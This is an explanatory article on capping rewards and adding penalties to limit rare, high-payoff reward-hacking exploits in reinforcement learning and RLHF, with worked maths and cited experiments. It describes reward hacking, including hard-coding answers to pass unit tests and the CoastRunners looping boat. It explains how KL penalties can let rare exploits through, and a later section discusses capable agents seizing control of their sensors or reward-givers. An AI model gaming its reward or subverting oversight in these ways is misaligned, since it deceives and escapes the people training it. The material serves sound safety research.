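# Reward caps and penalties as limits on rare, high-payoff exploits in reinforcement learning

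## What rare exploits are, and where the two remedies came from

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The designer decides how to compute the reward, and the computation usually only approximates what the designer wants. Training can therefore produce behaviour that raises the reward without accomplishing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of these behaviours rarely work but yield so much reward when they do that their average reward is higher than that of doing the task. Designers can respond by capping the reward at a set maximum. They can also subtract reward when the program moves away from its objective or when a check detects that it is exploiting a flaw.

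### Agent, policy and return

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms using a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent. At each step it observes a state, the room temperature, and takes an action, turning the heater on or off. It then receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one complete round, such as a day of heating. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly, but over many episodes training shifts the policy towards the actions that brought more reward.

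The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a thermostat that holds the right temperature for three steps has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9, and to infinity without discounting.

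The policy and the environment can both involve chance, so the same policy can have a high return in one episode and a low one in the next. Training aims to maximize the expected return, J(π), which is the average of G over all the episodes the policy π could produce. Rare events contribute to this average in proportion to their size. A strategy that yields 10,000 once in a thousand episodes and nothing otherwise has an expected return of 10, twice that of a strategy that yields 5 every time.

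### Two kinds of exploit

The thermostat's reward depends on a sensor, which stands in for the comfort of the people in the room. A heater that warmed only the sensor would earn the full reward while the people stayed cold. The sensor reading is a proxy reward, the number that training increases, which only approximates what the designer wants. Heating the room is the intended strategy, which earns reward by doing the task as the designer meant. Heating only the sensor is an exploit, a behaviour that earns proxy reward through a flaw in how the designer defined or computed the reward.

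*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives two examples whose difference matters for both remedies. In the first, an agent discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. This is a programming error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the surplus overwrites the memory beside it. If the reward is stored there, an agent that triggers the error can obtain an extremely high reward. Training reinforces this like any other way of earning reward, because nothing in the training signal marks it as a bug. In the second, an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes can close its eyes and leave the office dirty.

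A jackpot exploit seldom succeeds, but when it does, it yields far more reward than the intended strategy. The overflow may be hard to trigger and yields an enormous reward, but classing it as a jackpot exploit is an interpretation, because Amodei and colleagues did not estimate how often an agent would manage it. Closing the eyes is a reliable exploit. It works nearly every time and yields about the same reward as a clean office, because the robot sees no mess in either case. If an agent could trigger the overflow at will, that exploit would be both reliable and enormously rewarding. A cap would reduce its reward to the maximum allowed, but would not make it unattractive.

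Their list of the causes of reward hacking helps explain why both kinds occur. The robot closes its eyes because of what they called partially observed goals. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can only confirm cleanliness through imperfect perception. The overflow comes from complexity, since a workable hack is more likely to exist when the system has more parts and the agent has more strategies available. They also warned that a reward computed by a neural network may have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". An agent that drifts in that direction can get a very high reward without any error in the code.

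Reliable exploits are easy to find in current systems. Besides the cleaning robot, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists language models that hard-code answers to pass unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code. If the reward depends only on the tests, a hard-coded program that passes them earns the same reward as a correct one.

### The proposal to cap the reward

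Amodei and colleagues offered ten approaches to reward hacking and called them preliminary. One of these, reward capping, takes up three sentences. In some cases, they wrote, "simply capping the maximum possible reward may be an effective solution". A cap can prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies", but it cannot prevent strategies like a cleaning robot closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. They added that choosing the right cap could be subtle, because designers might need to limit total reward rather than reward per timestep.

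A per-step cap limits each reward, while a total cap limits the return of a whole episode. An agent can build up a large return from many small rewards, as one did in a boat-racing game by circling to collect power-ups instead of finishing the course. A per-step cap set above those small rewards would not affect this strategy.

Amodei and colleagues proposed capping without testing it. The experiments they suggested for this part of their paper involve "delusion boxes", devices in a simulated world with which an agent can distort its own perception. These resemble the closed-eyes example more than the overflow. For the overflow, they recommended careful engineering (formal verification, practical testing and isolating the agent from its reward signal) but cautioned that it would not catch every bug. The paper therefore supports capping as a plausible idea with a known limitation, but gives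 no evidence on how large the benefit is or how much capping impairs learning.

### Penalties and reward shaping

A penalty subtracts reward for behaviour that the designer wants to discourage. In an early case from 1998, a simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for approaching its goal, but not penalised for riding away from it, learned to ride in circles. Amodei and colleagues discussed penalties mainly as a guard against collateral damage. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, and the designer can give negative reward for that. But the designer has to anticipate the vase, the electrical socket, the walls and everything else the robot might damage. A penalty on an exploit has the same limit, because someone must have foreseen the exploit or built a detector that recognises it.

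Caps and penalties are both forms of reward shaping, which means adding to or transforming the reward to change how, or what, the agent learns. The term "shaping" comes from animal training, where the trainer rewards successive approximations to the desired behaviour. Some shaping only helps the agent find the same best policy sooner, but a cap that works against a rare, high-payoff exploit has to change which policy is best.

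### Why neither remedy can make a proxy safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could optimise a proxy with no risk at all. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

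They illustrated this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers the latter. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable. Omitting rooms is harmless here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more to the owner than any single room the proxy includes.

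That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of all days, while another cleans only the attic. The owner values the first at 1.5 and the second at 1. The proxy ignores the kitchen, so it scores them 0.5 and 1, which reverses the owner's ranking.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, and so gives the agent nothing to learn from, or if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) The proof relies on expected return being linear in a policy's visit counts, which record how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each visit count by the reward for that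 state and action, then adding the results, gives the expected return. The true reward and the proxy each define a direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. When the two directions differ, some small change in the visit counts raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, and when every policy is available, some policy makes that change.

The theorem still holds when the policy set is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. For finite sets of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists for any true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) rederives the main theorem as a special case of a broader one and adds a condition missing from the finite result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single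 line.

A per-step cap or a fixed penalty for certain actions turns one proxy reward into another, so the theorem still applies. The theorem does not rule out a safe total cap, because a total cap depends on the whole episode and the theorem covers only rewards computed from the current state and action. The example of the robot with its eyes closed shows that a total cap can still fail, since that robot's return never exceeds the return of a robot that cleans.

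The theorem shows what could go wrong but gives little indication of how often it does. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the policies it misranks. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A cap or a penalty can meet this standard without being perfect, and the standard is more useful for judging experiments.

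### Reward models, KL penalties and advantages

Skalse and colleagues concluded that designers who optimise a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or controlling the optimisation. Language model training does some of both and uses three further terms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict how people compare or rate a model's outputs, and its predictions replace a reward function written by the designer. The language model is the policy. In the standard set-up Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one completion, the reward model scores the whole completion, and there is usually no discounting. The reward model is a proxy, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) locates the danger in the regions where the proxy is inaccurate, which the policy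 can exploit.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving into such regions. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for completion y to prompt x, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average, over the completions that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A completion twenty times likelier under the trained policy than under the reference contributes ln 20, about 3, whenever it occurs. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The charge depends on distance from the reference policy, whether the change made the answers better or worse, and in this it differs from a penalty for moving away from the objective.

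The advantage is how much better an output scored than expected. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Methods differ in how they estimate the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization, one of the methods described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each score with the group's mean. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 3.0. Their mean is 1.0, so their advantages are −0.8, −0.6, −0.6 and +2.0. If the 3.0 came from an exploit, the update makes the exploit more likely and the three ordinary answers less likely.

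Later experiments tested caps in this setting. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a drawback that the 2016 proposal did not mention. A plain cap reduced hacking, but it gave excellent answers the same score as acceptable ones if both were above the limit, and performance sometimes fell below that of the unmodified reward.

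## How a cap changes which gamble pays

An ideal agent always finds the policy with the highest expected reward. Real training does not reliably do this, but assuming an ideal agent separates a cap's effect on incentives from its effect on learning. Suppose this agent can choose among three strategies. The intended strategy pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 9. A jackpot exploit pays 100,000 with probability 0.001, so its expected reward is 100. A reliable exploit pays 10 with probability 0.99, so its expected reward is 9.9.

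Without a cap the agent chooses the jackpot exploit, even though 999 attempts in 1,000 will earn nothing.

### Where to set the cap

A cap of c replaces each reward R with min(R, c), the smaller of the two numbers. Any cap of 10 or more leaves the value of the intended strategy at 9. The value of the jackpot exploit becomes 0.001c, which is less than 9 whenever c is below 9,000. With a cap of 10, it drops from 100 to 0.01.

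| Strategy | No cap | Cap of 9,500 | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended strategy | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Jackpot exploit | 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Reliable exploit | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.95 |

A cap cannot raise the intended strategy's expected reward above the reliable exploit's. Both earn the same reward when they succeed, so a cap lowers it equally for both, and the reliable exploit still succeeds more often. Making the reliable exploit worse than the intended strategy requires another change, such as a penalty when a detector catches the exploit.

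The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let the intended strategy pay a with probability p, and let an exploit pay a larger amount b with probability q. Suppose the exploit wins without a cap, so that qb > pa. If the cap is at least a, the exploit loses when qc < pa, or

c < pa/q.

In the example, pa/q is 0.9 × 10 / 0.001 = 9,000. If the cap c is below a, both strategies receive a reward of c when they succeed, so the exploit has the lower expected reward only if q < p. A cap can therefore make the exploit worse than the intended strategy only if the exploit succeeds less often, and in that case any cap below pa/q is enough.

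The designer seldom knows the exploit's success rate, q, which can also change. If practice raises q from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the threshold falls from 9,000 to 900, and a cap of 1,000 no longer works. Setting the cap at a, the full reward for doing the task, avoids the need to estimate q. Under that cap, any exploit that succeeds less often than the task has a lower expected reward than the task, however large the exploit's reward would be without the cap.

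For strategies with many possible rewards, none of them negative, the capped expected reward is

E[min(R, c)] = ∫₀ᶜ P(R > t) dt,

the area under the curve that gives the probability of earning more than t, measured only as far as t = c. For the intended strategy this curve is a strip 10 long and 0.9 high. For the jackpot exploit it is a strip 100,000 long and 0.001 high, and a cap of 10 cuts away all but the first ten-thousandth of it.

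### Ranking by the chance of reaching the cap

When every success pays at least c, a strategy's capped value is c times its probability of reaching the cap. Since c is the same for every strategy, the agent ranks them by that probability alone. The ranking doesn't depend on how far a reward would have exceeded the cap or how the agent earned it.

A cap that is too low can therefore change which honest strategy is worth most. Suppose a more cautious way of doing the task earns a reward of 8 every time. Without a cap, it is worth less than the intended strategy, 8 against 9. With a cap of 8, it is still worth 8, but the intended strategy is worth only 7.2. The order reverses when the cap falls below 8/0.9, or about 8.9. A designer who prefers the intended strategy to both the cautious one and the jackpot exploit can use any cap between about 8.9 and 9,000. The range is this wide because the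 jackpot is so rare.

In some tasks, the designer wants the rare, very large rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit. Extreme gains and losses are normal in financial returns. If the designer clips the reward to a fixed interval, the agent has no incentive to consider how large a huge gain or loss is, so the clipped reward would also be a flawed proxy.

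### Capping outcomes and capping averages

The cap has to apply to each outcome before averaging. The jackpot exploit's average is 100, so capping the average at 10 leaves it worth 10, still more than the intended strategy's 9. Lowering this cap to 8 only produces a three-way tie. No cap on the average can put the jackpot exploit behind a strategy with a lower average, because min(x, c) never falls as x rises. Nor can any other increasing function of the average, including a sigmoid.

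The order of capping and averaging matters when a designer computes rewards in batches. Suppose the agent tries the jackpot exploit 10,000 times and succeeds 10 times. It earns a total of 1,000,000, or an average of 100 per attempt, which a cap of 10 on the batch average reduces to 10. If the designer instead caps each attempt at 10 before averaging, the ten successes earn 10 each, and the average is 0.01 per attempt.

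### Rare exploits under a KL penalty

The KL penalty on a language model might already limit rare, high-payoff exploits, since raising the probability of something the reference policy almost never does should incur a large penalty.

It can be very cheap. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs and the trained policy produces it once in a thousand, with all other outputs scaled down evenly. The KL divergence is

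0.001 · ln(1,000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. If the exploit pays a million, this small shift adds about 1,000 to the expected reward. If a cap limits it to 10, the shift adds about 0.01. The KL cost is identical in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues examined how far this can go. The answer depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference policy. Write F̄(x) for the probability that the reward exceeds x. The distribution is heavy-tailed if

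e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In a heavy-tailed reward distribution, such as a Pareto or lognormal, the probability of exceeding a given reward shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that reward grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this probability shrinks at least exponentially fast.

Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean. For every target M and every budget ε, however large the target and however small the budget, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference is below ε. To construct it, choose a high reward level t and scale up all outcomes above t until their total probability is m/t, where m is the gain in the mean that one wants. Scale the remaining outcomes down to compensate. Each of the favoured outcomes pays more than t, so together they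 contribute more than m to the mean. The KL divergence is about

(m/t) · ln[(m/t) / F̄(t)].

As t rises, the factor m/t shrinks while the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product falls towards zero. For instance, suppose m is 1,000 and the reference policy exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³. The KL divergence is then about 0.03 nats at t = 1,000,000 and about 0.00005 nats at t = 1,000,000,000. If the probability is instead e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence stays near 1,000 nats no matter how high t is.

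By Theorem 2, when tails are light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, which approaches its reference value as the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

The proxy reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an output and X is the reward's error. If V has a light tail but the error gives U a heavy one, a policy very close to the reference policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its utility stays near the reference level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of rewards to policies that generate text token by token, with a reward that depends only on the finished text.

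They remark that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the effect. A capped reward has no tail above the cap, so Theorem 2 applies to it. For rewards between 0 and c, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy at KL divergence D from the reference can gain at most c√(D/2) in expected reward. With a cap of 10 and a divergence of 0.006, no exploit can add more than about 0.55 to expected reward.

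Bounding the average reward does not give this protection. Kwa and colleagues consider training that maximises a bounded function of the expected reward, such as a sigmoid, minus the KL divergence from the reference policy. When the reward error is heavy-tailed, a rare exploit can bring the sigmoid close to its maximum while adding almost no KL divergence. The policies that score best on this objective then stay very close to the reference policy and are hardly more useful than it.

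These theorems show that bad policies exist close to the reference policy, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. To argue that the danger is real when a designer holds the KL divergence fixed, they describe a model that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward and how much reward each hack yields. To raise the average reward without raising the KL divergence, the model must make hacks yield more and either hack less often or lower the quality of its responses. Once the average reward is already large, lowering quality is the better option. They think utility will probably end up near zero, but don't prove it. Capping the reward for each outcome at c prevents the model from making hacks yield more than c.

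### How the cap and the penalty work together

The strength of the KL penalty still matters after the designer has capped the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the standard formula for the best policy under a KL limit. In the notation of a penalty with coefficient β, it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

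Every output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and every other output has a reward of 9. If the exploit's reward is a million, the optimal policy produces it more than half the time unless β exceeds about 72,000. If rewards are capped at 10, the exploit's reward is only 1 higher than that of any other output, and the optimal policy produces it more than half the time only if β is below about 0.07. With the cap, the exploit's probability rises from one in a million to 2.7 in a million at β = 1, and to about 2 per cent at β = 0.1.

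With a cap on reward, an ordinary KL penalty is enough to prevent rare exploits, unless the penalty is too weak. The outcome depends on the exploit's reward advantage divided by the KL coefficient, β. This may be why lowering the reward ceiling and raising β had similar effects in the 2025 experiments on reward shaping in RLHF.

### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result, Theorem 4. If the utility V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero, despite the error.

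The formula for the optimal policy explains this. Because U = V + X, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the part that depends on the error has no effect on the distribution of V, and the policy favours high utility exactly as it would with a perfect reward. Take V and X to be normal with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy has an average utility of 10 and an average error of 40. The proxy reward of 50 greatly overstates the quality of the outputs, but the quality has still improved. (The last line of the proof in the paper's appendix assumes the infinite limit that it sets out to establish. The factorisation supplies the missing argument when both tails are as light as the normal distribution's.)

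Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They also show that it can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold are kept, an excellent output passes only if V itself exceeds the threshold, whereas a mediocre one can pass because of a large error. At a threshold of 6, mediocre outputs are roughly a million times more common among those that pass. Raising the threshold further doesn't produce excellent outputs, and average utility stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the correct limit appears to be 1, because the mediocre outputs with V near 1 need the smallest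 errors to pass.

In experiments that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023, optimising against small reward models eventually lowered the quality of the outputs. This should not happen if the reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, because outputs with large positive errors tend to have features that people dislike. A cap does not affect such outputs if they score below it.

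### The tails of real reward models

Whether language models need a cap against catastrophic Goodhart depends partly on whether their reward models have heavy tails. Strictly, none do, because a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest possible reward. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

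One test of whether reward scores are heavy-tailed used two open reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

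Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme end of a distribution, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence it found scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward. These tests found none of the exploits described in Theorem 1, which yield enormous rewards while keeping the policy close to Llama. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

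Two years later, Zhang and colleagues likewise described widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails to study them. They did this by raising the reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while preserving its sign, which keeps the ranking of outputs but stretches the extremes. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on this reward with a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept climbing, while the score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then collapsed.

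They then trained a policy to attack an unmodified reward model by searching for token patterns that score highly without being meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, this policy's rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This is some evidence that tails measured on ordinary text understate what optimisation can find. It does not confirm the conditions of Theorem 1, because the theorem concerns the reward distribution under the reference policy, and because a tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still count as light.

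Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Moving an exploit from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.006 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 0.69 nats. In both of their experiments, the stand-in for quality rose and levelled off under this penalty without collapsing. Their theoretical guarantee covers tails that fall off like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, including some heavy ones, but not tails that fall off as a power of x, like the 1/t³ example above. A cap needs no assumption about the tail, but it changes the reward for good outputs as well as for exploits.

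### Making the maximum more certain

Under a cap, the agent can improve only by reaching the maximum more often. With a cap of 10, raising the probability of success from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.9 to the expected reward. Raising it to 0.999 adds another 0.09, and to 0.9999 another 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an ideal agent will keep adding precautions if taking them has no downside.

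Some precautions, such as checking the work twice, are harmless, but others are exploits. Amodei and colleagues imagined their cleaning robot covering messes with material it cannot see through, or hiding from people so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. Either could make a perfect score more certain than cleaning would. An agent can also make a high score more certain by repeating an exploit. If total reward is capped at 10 and the agent can try the jackpot exploit as often as it likes within an episode, 2,302 attempts give it a better than 90 per cent chance of reaching the cap, so the exploit again beats the intended strategy.

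This objection is most serious for highly capable agents, which might find that the surest way to a maximal reward is to take control of their sensors, their power supply or the people who assign the reward. Nick Bostrom raised this kind of worry about agents with limited goals in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne did so for reward-seeking agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022).

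One reply is that a cap leaves the agent little to gain from an exploit. The intended strategy already earns 9 out of a possible 10, so an exploit can add at most 1. Any penalty above 1 for drastic action is enough to deter it, whereas without the cap, the penalty would have to exceed 91 to deter the jackpot exploit. Designers can reduce the possible gain further by choosing tasks that the agent can do reliably. If the intended strategy succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, an exploit can add only 0.01.

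A cap also makes risky, drastic actions less attractive. A plan to seize control of the reward that works half the time has an expected value of 5, less than doing the task. Without a cap, the same plan could be worth 50,000. A capped agent accepts only plans that are more reliable than the intended strategy.

Both replies have limits. The first requires a penalty on the drastic action, which a cap does not provide. The second gets weaker as agents become more capable, because a capable agent's drastic plans may well succeed more often than its honest work. The replies are therefore much stronger for agents that are poor at subverting their own oversight than for agents that are very good at it.

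Experiments with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, suggest that bounded scores do not prevent more ordinary hacking. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) describe bounded outputs as typical of reward models. They had Phi-3-Mini-Instruct answer mathematics and science questions, and used each of four reward models to select the best of 4,096 answers. In four of the twelve combinations of reward model and test set, the selected answers were less accurate than the model's ordinary answers, although one of these drops was small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop was 12.7 per cent, on a set of mathematics and chemistry questions.

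A cap could do little here, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Passing every score through a sigmoid leaves the winner unchanged, and a hard cap only creates ties among the answers above it. Jain and colleagues instead added random noise to the scores, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty when there are many samples. This turned the 12.7 per cent loss into a gain of 1.9 per cent, though the gain was smaller than its margin of error.

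Another response to the objection is to replace the maximiser with a satisficing agent, which accepts any strategy whose expected reward reaches a set level. With a cap of 10 and a level of 8.5, it would reject the jackpot exploit and accept the intended strategy. It would also accept the reliable exploit, and would have no reason to prefer either of these two strategies.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) makes the choice among acceptable options random. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a reference policy might take and samples from the best-scoring fraction, say the top 1 per cent, in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was, so a one-in-a-million exploit has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen, even if its reward is unlimited. However, if the reference policy already uses a reliable exploit 1 per cent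 of the time and that exploit scores highest, the quantilizer will use it every time. Kwa and colleagues analysed a closely related rule, which samples from the reference policy's outputs above a reward threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to the reference policy's level.

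## Capping each reward or capping the total

Each strategy compared so far was a single gamble with one reward. Many tasks instead give small rewards over time, so the designer must decide whether to cap each reward or their sum.

A per-step cap of c limits the return of a T-step episode to cT. In a task that never ends, discounting sets the limit at

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With c = 1, the limit is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. An exploit that would have yielded a reward of 100,000 in a single step now yields 1, so a per-step cap limits large one-off rewards, roughly in line with the earlier condition on the cap. It does little to limit an exploit that yields a small reward repeatedly.

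### A loop of small rewards

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way around the track.

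Each reward in this loop is the ordinary one for hitting a target, so a per-step cap at or above that amount has no effect. If all the targets are worth the same, a lower cap reduces points on the course and in the lagoon by the same proportion, so the loop keeps its 20 per cent lead.

A per-step cap can even make a loop more rewarding than the intended task. Suppose that finishing a race gives a reward of 150 in a single step, while circling gives 1 every ten steps, or 100 over a 1,000-step episode. Without a cap, finishing gives the higher total. A per-step cap of 10 cuts the reward for finishing to 10 but leaves the total for circling at 100.

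DeepMind (2020) described the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. Language-model training that scores each step of a solution has a similar weakness, because a longer solution can collect more total reward even if the reward for each step is capped.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The best-known per-step cap comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and was unrelated to exploits. In that paper, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates the return that will follow each action. They trained it on seven Atari 2600 games, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 and leaving zeros unchanged, then measured performance on the real scores. Their 2015 version clipped rewards to the interval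 from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when a game's score changes in whole points.

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards because scores differ widely between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The size of a training update depends on the size of the error in the predicted return, so a learning rate that suits one game can be far too large or too small for another. Clipping made it easier to use one learning rate for every game. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that it might hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

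A cap of 1 is below most of the rewards that Atari games give for playing well. An agent under this cap maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a simplified game of bowling with one throw. If the reward is the number of pins knocked down and the designer clips it to 1, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. For the Atari game Bowling, the paper lists scores of 30 for Rainbow, an earlier agent trained on clipped rewards, 35 for random play and 161 for an average human.

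*Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that results with clipping tend to be good overall because many Atari games happen to suit an agent that only counts its rewards. The same cap could do badly in a task where one action matters much more than the rest.

### Training without clipping

Clipping solves a numerical problem by changing the agent's goal. Two later methods were designed to solve the problem without changing the goal, and their results show how much clipping had been changing the agent's behaviour.

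Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed Pop-Art. It leaves the rewards as they are but rescales the number that the network has to predict. Let Y be the training target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of what follows. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these targets and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer:

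w_new = (σ/σ_new) · w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

These adjustments exactly cancel the change of scale, so the network's predictions of the actual return stay the same.

A small experiment tested the effect of rare, very large targets. A network learned to output the values of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, a small learning rate worked best because it avoided damage from the rare examples, but it slowed learning on all the others. Normalising without adjusting the last layer allowed faster learning, but each rare example spoiled the predictions for the others. Pop-Art, which normalises and also adjusts the last layer, avoided both problems.

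The main experiment trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on 57 Atari games with clipping, with Pop-Art, and with neither. With neither, the typical size of the updates varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this to almost four, and Pop-Art to less than two. Pop-Art and clipping were close in overall score. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 games. Across all 57, the median difference was 0.4 per cent and the mean difference was 34 per cent, both in favour of Pop-Art.

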